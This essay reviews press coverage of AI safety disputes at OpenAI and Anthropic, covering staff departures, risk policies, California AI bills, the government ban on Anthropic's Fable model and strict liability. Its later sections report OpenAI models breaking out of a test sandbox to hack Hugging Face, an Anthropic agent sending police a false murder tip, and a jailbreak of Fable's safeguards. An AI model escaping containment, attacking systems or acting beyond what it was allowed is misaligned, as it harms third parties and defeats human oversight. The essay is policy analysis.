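
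### Murati, GPT-4o and Brundage

Murati and the research executives Bob McGrew and Barret Zoph resigned on 25 September 2024. Kahn's sources had named Murati and McGrew in the compute dispute. Altman told staff that the departures were abrupt but amicable and uncoordinated. Meyer included Murati's resignation in a series of exits "either explicitly or likely related to the company's shifting stance on AI safety", and cited Fortune's earlier reporting that she often had to settle arguments between safety researchers and the commercial side. Hetzner's story contains no statement from her that safety was a reason she left, though one might infer that settling those arguments wore her out.

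Meyer also repeated a claim that OpenAI had given its staff just nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o, a model it launched in May 2024. The claim comes from "sources familiar with the situation". He does not say how many, and he includes no response from OpenAI. One named tester would have been better evidence than several anonymous ones. The nine-day figure is also hard to judge without knowing how many people did the testing, what they had already learned from earlier versions, and which tests they skipped.

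Miles Brundage's departure from OpenAI prompted Meyer's article. Brundage had led the AGI Readiness team, which advised on how OpenAI and society should prepare for AGI, and OpenAI was disbanding it. In a long public post he wrote that OpenAI had placed increasingly tight limits on what he could publish. Kokotajlo, also a former employee, had made much the same complaint under his own name two months earlier. But Altman had commented on drafts of Brundage's post, and OpenAI had offered to support his future work with funding, computing credits and early access to models. Brundage had not decided whether to accept, because accepting might compromise his independence. An OpenAI spokesperson wished him well. Meyer speculated that losing parts of his job to newly hired executives may have been the "final straw", but acknowledged that the post does not mention this.

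Five months later Brundage accused OpenAI of rewriting its history. In 2019 the company had held back GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse, then released it in stages. In a 2025 post about safety, OpenAI presented that caution as the product of an outdated belief that AGI would arrive in one sudden leap. Brundage, who had helped plan the release, replied on X that none of that caution had rested on that belief and that the staged release "was 100% consistent" with OpenAI's current approach. He worried that the company was shifting the burden of proof, so that anyone wanting to delay a model would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

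*OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) adds outsiders' views on the two posts, which were already public. Robert Trager of Oxford told Nolan that gradual release works best when each model differs little from the last, which may not hold for OpenAI. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic, called OpenAI's post "marketing". OpenAI did not comment. Brundage was at OpenAI in 2019, so his evidence on why people there were cautious that year is strong, but he had left by 2025 and was guessing about what the company hoped to achieve with its post.

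The Next Web reported that OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, after 16 months, and made the team's leader "chief futurist". The Next Web described the team as Superalignment's successor.

### The "OpenAI Files" and OpenAI's risk policy

In June 2025 two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published the "OpenAI Files", a long collection of complaints about the company's governance, leadership and culture. Nolan noted that much of it had already appeared in the press. The Files draw on lawsuits, social media posts, open letters and news reports. They are useful as an index, but they cannot corroborate the press reports they are based on. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune about them.

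The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnson, turned up again a year later as one of Fortune's experts. In July 2026 OpenAI had disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face by two of its models. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, asked whether this obliged OpenAI to stop developing them. Under its Preparedness Framework, a published and voluntary risk policy, OpenAI promises to halt development of any model that reaches the "Critical" level until it has specified adequate safeguards. For cybersecurity there are two ways to reach that level:

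- The model finds and exploits previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without help.
- Given only a general goal, it devises and carries out a wholly new strategy for attacking a well-defended target.

Johnson thought that on "a plain reading" the models had crossed the threshold. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI thought it looked "awfully like" they had, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if they had not, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold works. All three work for groups that campaign on AI policy. Johnson also gave the best argument against his own reading, which is that the framework requires exploits "of all severity levels" and the ones used against Hugging Face may not have been severe enough. The incident seems to fit the second route better, but someone has to decide whether Hugging Face was well defended and whether the strategy was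 new.

OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions. It said instead that it was conducting a review with outside advisers, overseen by its own Safety and Security Committee, and would publish a technical report.

A similar argument took place in February, when safety experts told Fortune that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its policy required at the lower "High" level. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work alone for long periods, and said this model had not shown that ability. The models in the July incident reportedly ran by themselves for days, so OpenAI would find it hard to use that defence again.

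### Coxon's resignation and the October firings

Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. In *After a decade of failed bills and resignations, Washington discovers it cares*, Gioino (2026) counted him as at least the fifth insider in three years to warn that the industry was moving too fast to be safe. Her four earlier examples leave out both Kokotajlo and Brundage. His post drew more than 100 million views within days, and she noted that he had given up substantial wealth to speak. She thought his case stood out because a current employee supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly agreed within hours, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. The 10% figure is a judgement, and other experts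 would give very different numbers. His statement about the missing plan is stronger evidence, since he is among the people who would know of one.

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal, not Fortune, broke the story. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), published by the Associated Press, gave both sides. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke clear rules on sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

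The researchers blamed OpenAI's priorities. Korbak wrote that the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, and according to the researchers' letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

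The two accounts overlap more than the headlines suggest. Both concern the sharing of information, and the dispute is over whether it broke a rule and whether that was the real reason. OpenAI did not describe what the three had shared, so outsiders cannot tell.

### The nonprofit and Musk's lawsuit

In November 2023 Kahn called OpenAI's structure "basically a time bomb". Investors' profits were capped, at as much as 100 times their money for the earliest investors, and they had no vote on who ran the company. The case for changing the structure was largely financial. OpenAI had received $130.5 million in donations as a pure nonprofit, far too little to compete with Google DeepMind, and by September 2024 it was trying to raise capital at a reported valuation of $150 billion.

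Hetzner described the first plan that month, under which OpenAI would free its business from the nonprofit's control. The valuation and a possible 7% stake for Altman came from other outlets' reporting. Fortune added a comment from an OpenAI spokesman, who said the nonprofit was "core" to the mission and would continue to exist, but did not explain what it would do.

OpenAI dropped that plan in May 2025. Under the new plan, Nolan reported, the nonprofit would control the business, which would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. SiliconANGLE calls the company OpenAI Group PBC in *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026). Fortune's descriptions of the result differ slightly. In June 2025 Nolan described a corporation "controlled by the nonprofit", while in May 2026 Fortune (2026) wrote that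 after the restructuring the nonprofit's board "no longer had sole control". Both can be true if the board kept some powers and shared others, but a reader would need the corporate documents to know which powers it kept.

Musk went further, claiming that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity he helped fund into a business and enriched themselves. He wanted the court to undo the for-profit structure and send $150 billion to a charitable trust. Altman and the other cofounders replied that he had known of their plans all along, according to PBS. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that a nine-person advisory jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late, and never reached the question of whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. The judge dismissed his claims in May 2026. She thought the evidence on timing so substantial that she had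 been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot". Musk vowed to appeal.

Fortune's verdict story took its courtroom details from CNBC, Reuters and Wired. Its own contribution was a passage from Kahn's earlier analysis, in which he reported that most legal analysts thought Musk would lose and said he was surprised the case had come to trial.

### What a name or a document adds

Because Kokotajlo gave his name, readers can work out what he was in a position to know, when he stopped being in that position, and what he risked by speaking. They can't do this for the unnamed sources on the nine days of GPT-4o testing. A name also gives the company a specific person to contradict. But it can make a witness's guesses seem as authoritative as his facts. Kokotajlo knew roughly how many colleagues had left but only suspected why, and by October Fortune was repeating the number without naming him. Former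 employees who speak openly are also an unusual group, because they are often unhappy and can bear the consequences. Those who stayed have more to lose by talking, whatever they think of the company.

Documents can reflect the interests of the people who write them. Financial records are the most reliable kind, and the figures for 2022 were better evidence of OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft than any insider's impression could have been, though readers had to trust Kahn's description of them. A policy like the Preparedness Framework is good evidence of what OpenAI promised but not of what it did. The board's announcement of 17 November 2023 was authentic, public and written by the people who fired Altman, but they chose not to say what he had been less than candid about.

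## Analysis and opinion: Jeremy Kahn's views, Anthropic, AI laws and summits

Kahn also makes arguments about AI in newsletter essays, magazine features and a book. Readers can check his reasoning without having to trust an anonymous source, and in several cases they can compare what he wrote with what happened next.

### *Mastering AI*

Kahn published *Mastering AI* on 9 July 2024, seven weeks after his report on the Superalignment team's compute. He had interviewed Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, and Amodei of Anthropic, along with economists, philosophers, artists and executives. He summarised the book in that day's newsletter, *AI could deliver us a superpowered future* (Kahn, 2024).

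Kahn expects large benefits if companies design AI carefully and governments regulate it vigilantly. Productivity would rise, every student would have a personal tutor, and researchers would find new treatments for disease. He also thinks AI could improve public debate by persuading people to abandon conspiracy theories.

Most of the dangers he lists could come from AI that already existed in 2024. He warns that people who depend on AI may lose some of their memory, critical thinking and writing ability, and that people who talk to chatbots may find it harder to form relationships. He says badly regulated AI would also depress wages, concentrate corporate power, and increase fraud, cybercrime and misinformation. He calls the chance that a superintelligence could threaten humanity's existence "remote" but not zero, and thinks it deserves "some effort" as long as this doesn't crowd out work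 on the more immediate problems.

Kahn thought extinction unlikely, but he had just reported at length on OpenAI's failure to fund work to prevent it. These are consistent, because a company breaking a public promise is news whether or not the danger is large.

His most important remedy is to keep human judgement and empathy central to decisions in policing, war, lending and welfare. He also wants developers to build AI that complements workers. Researchers could encourage this by testing how well people perform with AI's help, and governments could use a targeted "robot tax" to discourage companies from replacing staff. These proposals mainly concern how organisations use AI. Apart from his general call for regulation, little in the summary would stop a lab from releasing a dangerous model.

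### LeCun, Aschenbrenner and Gates

In June 2023, a year before the book, Kahn heard Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, speak at a company event in Paris. LeCun thought even "remote" overstated the risk. He said it was "just preposterous" that people might accidentally build a superintelligence that escaped their control. He compared worrying about AI safety to asking someone in 1930 about the safety of the turbojet, before anyone had invented it. He was confident that people were "not stupid enough" to give vast power to systems they had not tested in sandboxes, or sealed-off computing environments. He also predicted that developers would almost completely abandon large language models (LLMs), the technology behind ChatGPT, within a few years.

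In *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers 'preposterous'*, Kahn found LeCun's views "bracing" and covered them at length. He also pointed out that LeCun's opposition to licensing suited Meta, which gave away many of its models. He was more critical of the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who had just published an essay dividing those warning of AI doom into zealots and companies that would profit from regulation. Kahn thought Andreessen attacked straw men and was "way too sanguine" about the harm AI could already do, but he still told readers the essay was worth reading.

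LeCun's predictions have had mixed results. Anthropic and OpenAI still build their main products on LLMs. OpenAI did test its models in a sandbox in July 2026, and they broke out of it and hacked Hugging Face. But LeCun also said there might be no way to put guardrails on an LLM that users couldn't easily get around, and that has held up well.

Kahn's coverage of a dispute about AGI the following summer was less satisfying. *A former OpenAI researcher sees a clear path to AGI this decade* (Kahn, 2024) opens with Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had started an investment fund after OpenAI fired him from its Superalignment team. Kahn said it would be easy to dismiss Aschenbrenner's 164-page essay as marketing for the fund, but explained its argument anyway.

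Aschenbrenner measures progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. In Kahn's summary, larger models and better algorithms together add half an order of magnitude of "effective compute" a year. That is roughly a threefold gain each year, or 10-fold in two years and 100-fold in four. "Unhobbling" adds more, through methods such as training with human feedback or letting a model use a calculator. Aschenbrenner forecast a total gain of at least five orders of magnitude by 2027, which he thought would be enough for AGI.

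Kahn gives five orders of magnitude as 10,000 times, but it is 100,000. He also seems to have merged two terms that Aschenbrenner counts separately, hardware and algorithms. In the essay, each adds about half an order of magnitude a year, which makes roughly four orders in four years. Kahn's version yields only two, so the other three have to come from unhobbling, the vaguest part of the argument. This makes the forecast look weaker than it was.

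Kahn put LeCun and Gary Marcus in the opposing camp. Both think unreliability is built into LLMs and that scale won't fix it. Bill Gates took a similar position. He expected "two more turns of the crank" from larger models before the data ran out, and thought AGI would need "metacognition", a system's ability to reason about its own thinking. Kahn didn't choose between the camps, and concluded that most people "just want software that works". That is sensible advice for an executive with a budget, but it avoids the question of which camp is right, and if Aschenbrenner was right, Kahn's readers would soon have much bigger concerns than their return on AI spending.

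### "Welcome to the singularity"

In March 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived. In *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, Kahn (2026) replied that nobody could agree on what the term meant and that recent research papers contradicted Huang. That summer Altman said the singularity had begun. In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) cited an expert who said the Hugging Face break-in didn't prove it.

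The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI drives technological change faster than people can keep up. By November, Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, could also cite Elon Musk, Anthropic's Jack Clark and the founders of the payments company Stripe as saying it had started. Hassabis said humanity was only "in the foothills". Most of these people run AI companies. Kahn thought the label might be "a matter of interpretation" but said the acceleration was "not up for debate".

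Much of his evidence comes from Stripe. New sign-ups rose 50% in a year, and incorporations through its Atlas service more than doubled. A separate analysis of census data found 20% more one-person firms since 2025, while the formation of larger firms stayed fairly flat. These figures suggest that AI makes it easier to start a company alone, though a payments company's customers aren't a random sample of the economy. They are little evidence of whether humans can keep up. His example from mathematics fits the definition much better. In October OpenAI released 722 AI-generated papers on more than 370 open problems, and mathematicians may need months or years to understand the proofs.

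Kahn's view of the pace of AI has clearly changed. In July 2024 he called the best business uses of LLMs "nice incremental wins". His view of the danger is less clear. He used the word "vertigo" in 2024 to describe the questions ChatGPT had raised about jobs, schools, misinformation and killer AI, and in 2026 to describe a feeling that the technology was moving too fast "to control or understand". Three days after the feature, he was discussing proposals to slow the whole industry down. He now gives far more attention to loss of control, but he hasn't replaced "remote" with another estimate in any of these pieces.

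### SB 1047 and the law that followed

In 2024, California nearly enacted SB 1047, a bill on extreme AI risks. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and protect whistleblowers. The state's attorney general could have sued them over serious harm.

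Goldman discussed the bill in her August 2024 interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, shortly before the final vote. She reported critics' argument that such laws punish model developers when they should focus on how people use the models. The critics also noted that groups with ties to effective altruism, a movement partly concerned with existential risk, had backed the bill.

For the other side, she cited a letter that Kokotajlo and William Saunders, another former OpenAI researcher, sent to the bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener. They wrote that OpenAI's complaints "do not seem in good faith". Kokotajlo told her that OpenAI was betraying a 2022 plan. Under that plan, AI companies would study long-term risks and make voluntary commitments about what to do at dangerous thresholds, and lawmakers would use those commitments as a template.

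Goldman did not say what OpenAI's complaints were. The company had mainly argued that rules for frontier models should come from the federal government. A company could sincerely believe that and still support the 2022 plan, but that position is also convenient when Congress is unlikely to act. Kokotajlo knew about the plan firsthand, but he had left by the time OpenAI publicly opposed the bill.

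Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it regulated models based on their size and cost instead of how risky their uses were. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. It also protects whistleblowers, but omits SB 1047's audit and shutdown requirements. SB 53 is in some ways closer to Kokotajlo's plan than SB 1047 was, since the companies write the frameworks and the state holds them to what they publish.

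### The summits

Judging by their summits, national governments were meanwhile losing interest in safety. At Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries, including the US and China, signed a declaration that AI could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul the following May, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. The Paris meeting in February 2025 was called the "AI Action Summit", and the US and Britain declined to sign its declaration. US Vice President JD Vance told the audience he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. India called its 2026 meeting in New Delhi the "AI Impact Summit".

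By July 2026 Altman was proposing a more ambitious US-led system, in which at least Western governments would share safety standards in return for access to the technology. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable model is back*, thought the system might help those countries defend themselves against AI-powered attacks. He noted that one version would start from the G7, which excludes China. He saw momentum towards regulation at home and abroad but wasn't sure it would arrive in time.

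### Anthropic and the ban on Fable

His doubts came from the previous month's events. In April 2026 Anthropic had unveiled Mythos, a model it said was too dangerous for general release because of its hacking skills. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards meant to block those skills. AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* notes that Anthropic had also recently called for an "option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development.

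Three days after the release, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreigners living in the US, including Anthropic staff, so the company switched both models off for everyone. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), published that night, detailed the company's reply. Officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow, said it would draw similar abilities out of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and warned that the same standard would "essentially halt" new releases across the industry.

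That first story, written in the middle of the night, unsurprisingly relayed largely Anthropic's defence. It also quoted people who thought the company had brought the trouble on itself by advertising how dangerous its models were, and described the company's earlier quarrel with the Trump administration. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company tried to prevent their use in autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance.

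By 16 June, Kahn was reporting that many cybersecurity experts agreed the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from other models. More than 100 experts had signed a letter arguing that the models' value to defenders outweighed the risk. On 10 July, Fortune reported a British agency's finding that OpenAI's latest model probably had a similar weakness. That finding is the best support for Anthropic's complaint of unequal treatment, because it came from neither the company nor its customers.

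*The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026), written with Sebastian Herrera, is the magazine's fullest account and draws on more than half a dozen sources on various sides. Amazon's researchers had found the jailbreak and told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and they sent him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The next day the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the flaw or withdraw the models.

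The claims that the call was accidental and that Jassy stressed his concern about every lab's models matter to Amazon, which had invested $13 billion in Anthropic. Fortune's account of the White House call comes from two sources "familiar with Amazon", and the story of the surprise ultimatum comes from a source familiar with Anthropic. Each version suits the side it came from, but that doesn't make either one false.

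Kahn sometimes repeated Anthropic's larger claim in his own voice. In July he wrote that Mythos was special because it could link several software flaws into a working attack without help. He used this claim to question a report that a Chinese open-source model had caught up. The distinction between finding flaws and exploiting them is a good one, but he cited no test to support what he said about Mythos.

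### A licence by another name

Kahn was much more critical of the government. In *Decision on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, Kahn (2026) argued that the US "now has a mandatory licensing regime for frontier AI" but won't admit it. The government had shown that it could force a model off the market, but it had published no rules on what would be acceptable. In practice, a lab would need the government's consent to release any powerful model. Kahn sympathised with Anthropic's request for a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in law. Critics had called the request ironic because Amodei had long wanted a federal agency to license such models.

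Others made the same argument. AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* also describes an "ad hoc licensing regime". Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* uses similar terms for an informal White House request about Mythos that Anthropic could in theory have ignored. Kahn and Transformer both rely on Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, so the agreement is a little less broad than it looks.

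Ten days before the ban, Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary 30-day testing programme. Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* quotes the clause stating that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing. The Commerce Department used export law instead, so the clause doesn't refute Kahn and, if anything, supports his point about what the government won't admit.

His choice of the word "licensing" is easier to challenge. A licence normally comes before a product goes on sale, and Fable had been on sale for three days. The ban looked more like a product recall, which is also how Anthropic described it. The word fits OpenAI's case much better, because on 26 June the company held back the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reported Mythos's partial return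 the same day. The government lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June.

In October Kahn wrote that everything the Trump administration had done until then had been "couched as being voluntary", and that a new order to disclose incidents was the closest it had come to a mandate. This undercut his own argument. His June description was more accurate, because nobody had presented that month's export ban as voluntary.

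His predictions from June and July have a mixed record too. In June he thought the government's logic led "perhaps inevitably" to nationalising frontier AI. He set no date, but it had not happened by December. His July prediction that foreign customers would now hesitate to depend on American models was better supported. By August the British government was studying what losing access would cost.

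Kahn also thought Anthropic might have avoided the crisis with better political communication. On 30 June, Kahn (2026) observed that Amodei had not done what technology executives usually do to win Trump's favour. The next day, Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic restoring access to its most powerful AI models* that the company was promising closer cooperation with Washington. Kahn's suggestion may be good business advice, but it is in tension with his complaint about arbitrary power, since a company should not need the president's favour to sell a lawful product.

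In August Kahn sided more openly with Amodei. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it wanted rules only it could afford to follow. He also mocked the idea of a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers. The investor Gavin Baker claimed that Amodei had said Anthropic might one day be the world's only private company, which a spokeswoman called "complete and utter nonsense". Amodei replied that Anthropic favours rules that exempt smaller companies and less capable models. Kahn (2026) reported this reply in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* without checking it against particular bills. SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, supports Amodei's reply, because its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

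Kahn argued that regulated industries can still be competitive, citing San Francisco's more than 3,000 restaurants, which must follow food safety and labour rules. The example counters the claim that all regulation destroys competition, but it shows little beyond that. Opening a restaurant is cheap compared with training a frontier model, so a rule that restaurants can easily follow might still reduce competition in an industry with a handful of firms. Amodei conceded that the cost of compute already concentrates economic power.

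### Making developers pay

Strict liability would make AI companies pay for the harm they cause, whether or not they were careless. *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026), published on 13 October, begins with an Anthropic research agent that tried to fill in visa applications and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Neither act had much effect. Anthropic didn't tell the governments involved until months later, apparently because it had only just found the incidents in its logs.

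Under strict liability, a tiger's owner pays for the injuries it causes, however good the cage. Weil, a law professor who argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* for extending the doctrine to frontier AI, gives blasting with dynamite as another example. Courts call such activities abnormally dangerous when they are uncommon and can do great harm even when done carefully. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, thinks American law therefore already has a suitable category for advanced AI. However, the law professor Ryan Calo says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that courts are generally unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law. One difficulty is deciding whether frontier AI is uncommon, since very few companies train the models but hundreds of millions of people use them.

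Kahn names three drawbacks: strict liability might not work, it could curtail open-source AI, and it might push AI companies into their customers' businesses.

An example with invented numbers shows how it could fail. Suppose a precaution costs $5 million and removes a 1% chance of a $1 billion disaster. The expected saving is $10 million, so a company that must pay for all the damage will take the precaution. A startup worth only $200 million can't lose more than that, so its expected saving is $2 million and it will skip the precaution. Anthropic, which investors valued at $965 billion in May, has far more to lose, though even it couldn't pay for a large enough catastrophe.

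The open-source problem is that a developer who gives a model away can't supervise what people do with it and earns little from them to cover the damage. The third drawback is that an AI company that has to pay for what its customers do with its model may prefer to offer the finished service itself, where it can control the risks. This could make AI safer but ruin many of the companies whose executives read Fortune.

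Some opponents of regulation now support liability as a substitute for it. Marcus (2026) wants both in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, and the incidents that prompted Kahn's essay suggest why liability alone may not be enough. The visa forms and the false tip caused almost no damage, so strict liability would have cost Anthropic almost nothing. A plaintiff also has to know whom to sue, and according to a Reuters report that Porcaro cites, OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that its own models had broken into Hugging Face.
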